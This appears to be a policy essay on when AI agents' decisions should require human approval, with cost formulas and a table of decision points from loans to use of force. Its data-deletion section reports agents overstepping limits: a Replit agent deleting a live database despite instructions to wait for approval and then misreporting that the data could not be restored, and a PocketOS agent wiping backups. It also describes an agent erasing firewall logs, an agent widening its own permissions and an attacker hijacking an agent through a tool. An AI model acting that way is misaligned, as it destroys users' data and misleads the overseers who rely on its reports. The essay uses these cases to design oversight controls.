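Canada's federal government already uses criteria like these to decide when its own systems need a human. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels. The effects of Level I decisions are often reversible and brief, while those of Level IV decisions are often irreversible and perpetual. Under the directive's 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

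Departments determine a system's level by answering 65 risk questions in the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, worth up to 169 points. Level III starts at 51% of the maximum. The questions about impact, which cover reversibility as well as rights, health and economic interests, carry only 52 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the worst possible impact and no other points would score 31% and need no human decision. A department that documents enough safeguards can also reduce its score by 15%, which would take a system from 58% to 49% and out of Level III.

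The arithmetic shows that adding criteria together can hide a terrible result on one of them, although no real system would have the worst possible impact and score zero on everything else. A legislator should make some criteria enough on their own to require a person, so that a decision to detain someone needs one however good the data are.

### When is prior approval worth its cost?

As a way to catch errors, prior approval pays when

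*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss she prevents by blocking one. The loss each review causes, *k*, includes the delay and any sound actions she stops by mistake.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers and gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. Each wrong payment costs the company €50,000, so without review it loses an average of €50 per payment. A review costs €5.

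| Catch rate | Average loss averted per payment | Result after the €5 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | €35.00 | €30.00 gain |
| 14% | €7.00 | €2.00 gain |
| 10% | €5.00 | Break-even |
| 5% | €2.50 | €2.50 loss |

The 14% and 5% catch rates are close to those of Anthropic's testers overall and after 50 or more prompts. The testers were judging commands rather than payments, so the example is only an illustration, but it shows that fatigue alone can turn a gain into a loss. Over 10,000 payments, the company would gain €20,000 at the higher rate and lose €25,000 at the lower one.

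An automated check further weakens the case for human approval. If reviewers improved on the check by about 0.6 percentage points, as the testers did, their approval would prevent only about €0.30 in losses per payment.

The company could catch more mistakes by asking for approval less often. Suppose a reviewer gets 200 requests a day and, being tired, catches 5% of the mistakes. If ten of those requests contain half the mistakes, and she reviews only those ten and is alert enough to catch 17% of their mistakes, she catches 8.5% of all mistakes with a twentieth of the work. This depends on a person or program being able to pick out the right ten. Kaptein and colleagues similarly describe human approval as a step that a policy can call for, rather than a system of governance in itself. The policy has to specify when to ask, what to show the reviewer, and what her approval allows the agent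 to do next.

### What the formula leaves out

A company that applies the formula will count its own losses. An officer's eight-minute review of a refusal costs the lender $5.33 at $40 an hour. Suppose the officer catches 40% of wrong refusals, and each wrong refusal costs the lender $600 in profit and the applicant $8,000 in lost work.

| Refusals | Share that are wrong | Review is worth, to the lender | Review is worth, to lender and applicant together |
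|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cut-off | 2% | $4.80 | $68.80 |
| Far below it | 0.1% | $0.24 | $3.44 |

Left to itself, the lender wouldn't review either group. Once the applicant's loss counts too, review is clearly worth $5.33 near the cut-off, but not far below it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a legal duty may be necessary where the loss falls on someone else, and why it needn't cover every case. But distance from the cut-off is an imperfect guide. An applicant still deserves a review if she is far below the cut-off because the agent wrongly marked her payslip as forged and gave her a score of zero.

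The formula also assigns no value to a hearing, because an officer who listens to an applicant and still refuses her has prevented no loss.

The formula also omits answerability, so requiring a finance chief's signature on the accounts can be worthwhile even if the formula assigns it no value.

Average losses can be misleading when a single loss would be ruinous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €50 million also averages €50 per action, but the company might not survive the loss. Prior approval is a poor defence against this too, because someone who approves a million harmless actions is unlikely to be looking for the ruinous one. A limit that the agent can't exceed would protect the company better.

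### Twelve decision points

The table applies the criteria to the loan example and nine other decisions. In the third column, "contract" includes a company's own rules as well as its terms with customers, suppliers and insurers. The last column marks the rows where reasonable people disagree most about whether or how to require a person.

| Decision point | Form of requirement | Who should impose it | Strongest objection | Disputed? |
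|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting a loan applicant's documents and scoring her | A named manager answers for the scoring rules and tests them; nobody approves each score | Regulator | The score may settle the refusal before an officer sees the file | |
| Refusing a loan | An officer decides close cases and suspected forgeries; the rest get review on request | Statute | A well-tested system may treat applicants more fairly than officers do | Yes |
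| Issuing the loan contract and paying out | Limits per loan and per day, a power to stop, and approval above the limits before the contract | Regulator | Limits don't protect a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford | |
| Dismissing an employee | A manager decides after hearing the employee | Statute | Managers can be more biased than the system | |
| Refusing medical cover | A licensed clinician decides after reading the record | Statute | Insurers can hire clinicians who sign in batches | |
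| Making a large payment | Prior approval by someone who sees the original invoice; two people for the largest sums | Contract; regulator for banks | Automated checks and a holding period may catch more | |
| Signing company accounts | Named directors or executives answer for them | Statute | A signature doesn't prove that the signer understood the figures | |
| Filing a court document | A lawyer, or a litigant without one, reads the cited cases and signs | Court rules or statute | Software can check citations faster and more reliably | |
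| Deleting production data | Only a person with a separate login can make a deletion permanent | Contract; regulator for essential services | With good backups, nobody needs to approve anything | Yes |
| Releasing code | A second engineer approves changes to critical systems | Contract; regulator for essential services | Reviewers can't keep up with the code that agents write | Yes |
| Widening the agent's own permissions | Prior approval by someone responsible for the system, with an expiry date | Regulator | Companies will grant too much access at the start | |
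| Using force | A commander decides on each attack and can call it off | Treaty and statute | Missile defences have only seconds to react | Yes |

A statute makes most sense when a decision can seriously harm people who can rarely bargain over it, such as applicants and employees. Regulators are better placed to set thresholds and technical requirements because they can update them faster than a legislature can. If the loss falls mainly on the company that runs the agent, contracts are usually enough, since the company and its insurer already have good reason to prevent it. Contracts are not enough for a hospital or a power company, because the loss also falls on patients or customers.

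### Decisions about people

The row on refusing a loan is disputed because reviewing even the close cases slows down lending, and because officers bring their own biases. Someone who trusts a well-tested score over a loan officer's judgment could reasonably prefer that a person review a refusal only when the applicant asks. Reviewing the close cases before the lender refuses them still seems the better rule, because it costs little and helps people who would never complain.

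Dismissal meets nearly every criterion. It is severe and hard to undo, an employer makes far fewer such decisions than a lender does, and the employee often knows a relevant fact that is missing from the data, such as a broken conveyor. The manager should therefore hear the employee *before* deciding, which is more than California's SB 947 requires. The objection that managers are biased is serious, but an employer can use software to check their decisions, for example by flagging a manager who dismisses one worker for lateness that she tolerated in another.

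Requiring a licensed clinician to sign medical refusals doesn't by itself prevent batch signing. A statute could also require the clinician to open the patient's record and the insurer to log that she did. She could still open it without reading it, but a regulator could then easily spot an average of 1.2 seconds per case.

### Payments, accounts and court filings

For large payments, the reviewer needs to see the original invoice as well as the agent's summary. If that raises her catch rate from 5% to 70%, then using the figures above, the value of her approval rises from €2.50 to €35.

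Company accounts involve few decisions but much judgement, such as estimating which customers will pay what they owe. An agent can prepare these estimates, but a human should be accountable for them because investors rely on them without being able to check them.

A person and a program can divide the work of checking court filings. Software can confirm within seconds that a cited case exists. It is harder to judge whether the case supports the argument, and a lawyer who has read the case should be responsible for that judgment. People without a lawyer should be able to sign for themselves, because otherwise the rule would deny AI help to those least able to afford other help.

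### Deleting data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted his live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent did this during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

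Lemkin had asked for prior approval, but his instruction was only text that the agent could disregard, and nothing outside the agent blocked the command until he agreed. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. A law that requires prior approval should also require such controls where possible.

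The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it himself, and The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. A reviewer judging whether an action is reversible should therefore not rely on what the agent says.

SaaStr called the agent's direct access to production data the biggest problem. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving the rollback system, and promising a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on the development database, so its changes don't directly modify live data. These measures mostly limit what a mistake can destroy, without requiring anyone to approve more commands.

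TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a worse case from April 2026. An agent working for the startup PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting platform. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

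Engineers who prefer backups to approvals can use the formula to make a good case. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and a backup cuts the loss from €50,000 to €500, an approval step that catches 14% of errors is worth only €0.07 per deletion. But the backup has to be somewhere the agent can't access, and at PocketOS it wasn't. A sensible compromise is to let the agent mark data for deletion, but let only a person with a separate login make the deletion permanent after, say, a week. Companies with separate backups could reasonably skip even that step for their own data. Hospitals have less justification for skipping it with patient data, because patients never agreed to the risk.

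Activity logs deserve the same protection even when losing them would do little harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six government cyber agencies, gives an example in which a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the permissions for both, so it does both. The company keeps running but loses evidence it would need to find out who was responsible.

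### Releasing code

Backups help less when a company releases faulty code, because they can't recover sales lost during the outage. In March 2026, a six-hour failure on Amazon's retail site kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents in a week.

The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would now require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026) cites this report in *Proceed with caution*, but notes that Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. Roytburg adds that in internal documents obtained by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That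 could mean human approval, but it could also mean more automated tests or slower releases.

Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems after a brief interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. It blamed the interruption on misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and said the same could happen with any developer tool. If Amazon is right, it would make little sense to require a second person only when AI is involved.

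In the one retail incident that involved AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Having a person between the AI and the live system therefore didn't prevent the mistake. The best argument for asking a senior colleague is that they might have known the wiki was out of date. But a colleague who checked the advice against the same wiki would probably have approved it.

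People disagree about whether to require sign-off for code, mainly because agents can write it faster than people can read it. If senior engineers must approve everything, they will either hold up releases or skim. Letting any person sign off could also achieve very little. IMDA points out that people who build software by describing it to an agent may not be able to judge the code. It seems best to require a second engineer's approval only for systems whose failure would affect many people at once, and to rely on tests, gradual release and automatic rollback for the rest.

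### Widening the agent's own permissions

An agent that can change its own permissions can escape most of the other requirements in the table. For example, if the agent can edit the lender's $20,000 loan cap, it can raise the cap and approve larger loans. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommend controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. CyberScoop notes that under the guidance, system designers, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

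Prior approval suits an agent's requests for more access, because these should be rare and someone who knows the system can judge whether the agent needs it. The approver shouldn't be able to grant more access than she has, a limit IMDA recommends as a rule of thumb. This stops a junior employee from using an agent to open files that are closed to her.

The main weakness of requiring approval for new permissions is that a company may give the agent so much access at the start that it never needs to request more. In another example from the joint guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent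 appears to have done it. An approval rule for new permissions would not have helped. If permissions expired every few months, somebody would at least have to consider whether an agent that handles purchases still needs to read all the company's email.

### Using force

The formula does not work for deciding whether to attack, because it would need a price for the lives of people who never consented. The law of war also requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and there is no agreed way to calculate that balance. A person should therefore decide on each attack. That person needs enough information about the target and its surroundings to judge whether to refuse, and the power to call off the attack if circumstances change.

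Defences against incoming missiles are the clearest exception. They have only seconds to fire, so a commander has to switch them on in advance. This is acceptable if they engage only missiles and she has made sure that no airliners are nearby, because she has then made the decisions that need her judgement before the system starts.

Weapons that search an area for hours and attack any vehicle matching a description are much harder to agree on. Their supporters argue that approving each strike requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Opponents reply that a commander who approved the search at noon can't know that a family has since taken shelter beside the vehicle. The opponents have the better argument wherever civilians may be present. But an army that waits for approval may fear losing to one that doesn't, so a national statute is unlikely to last without a treaty.
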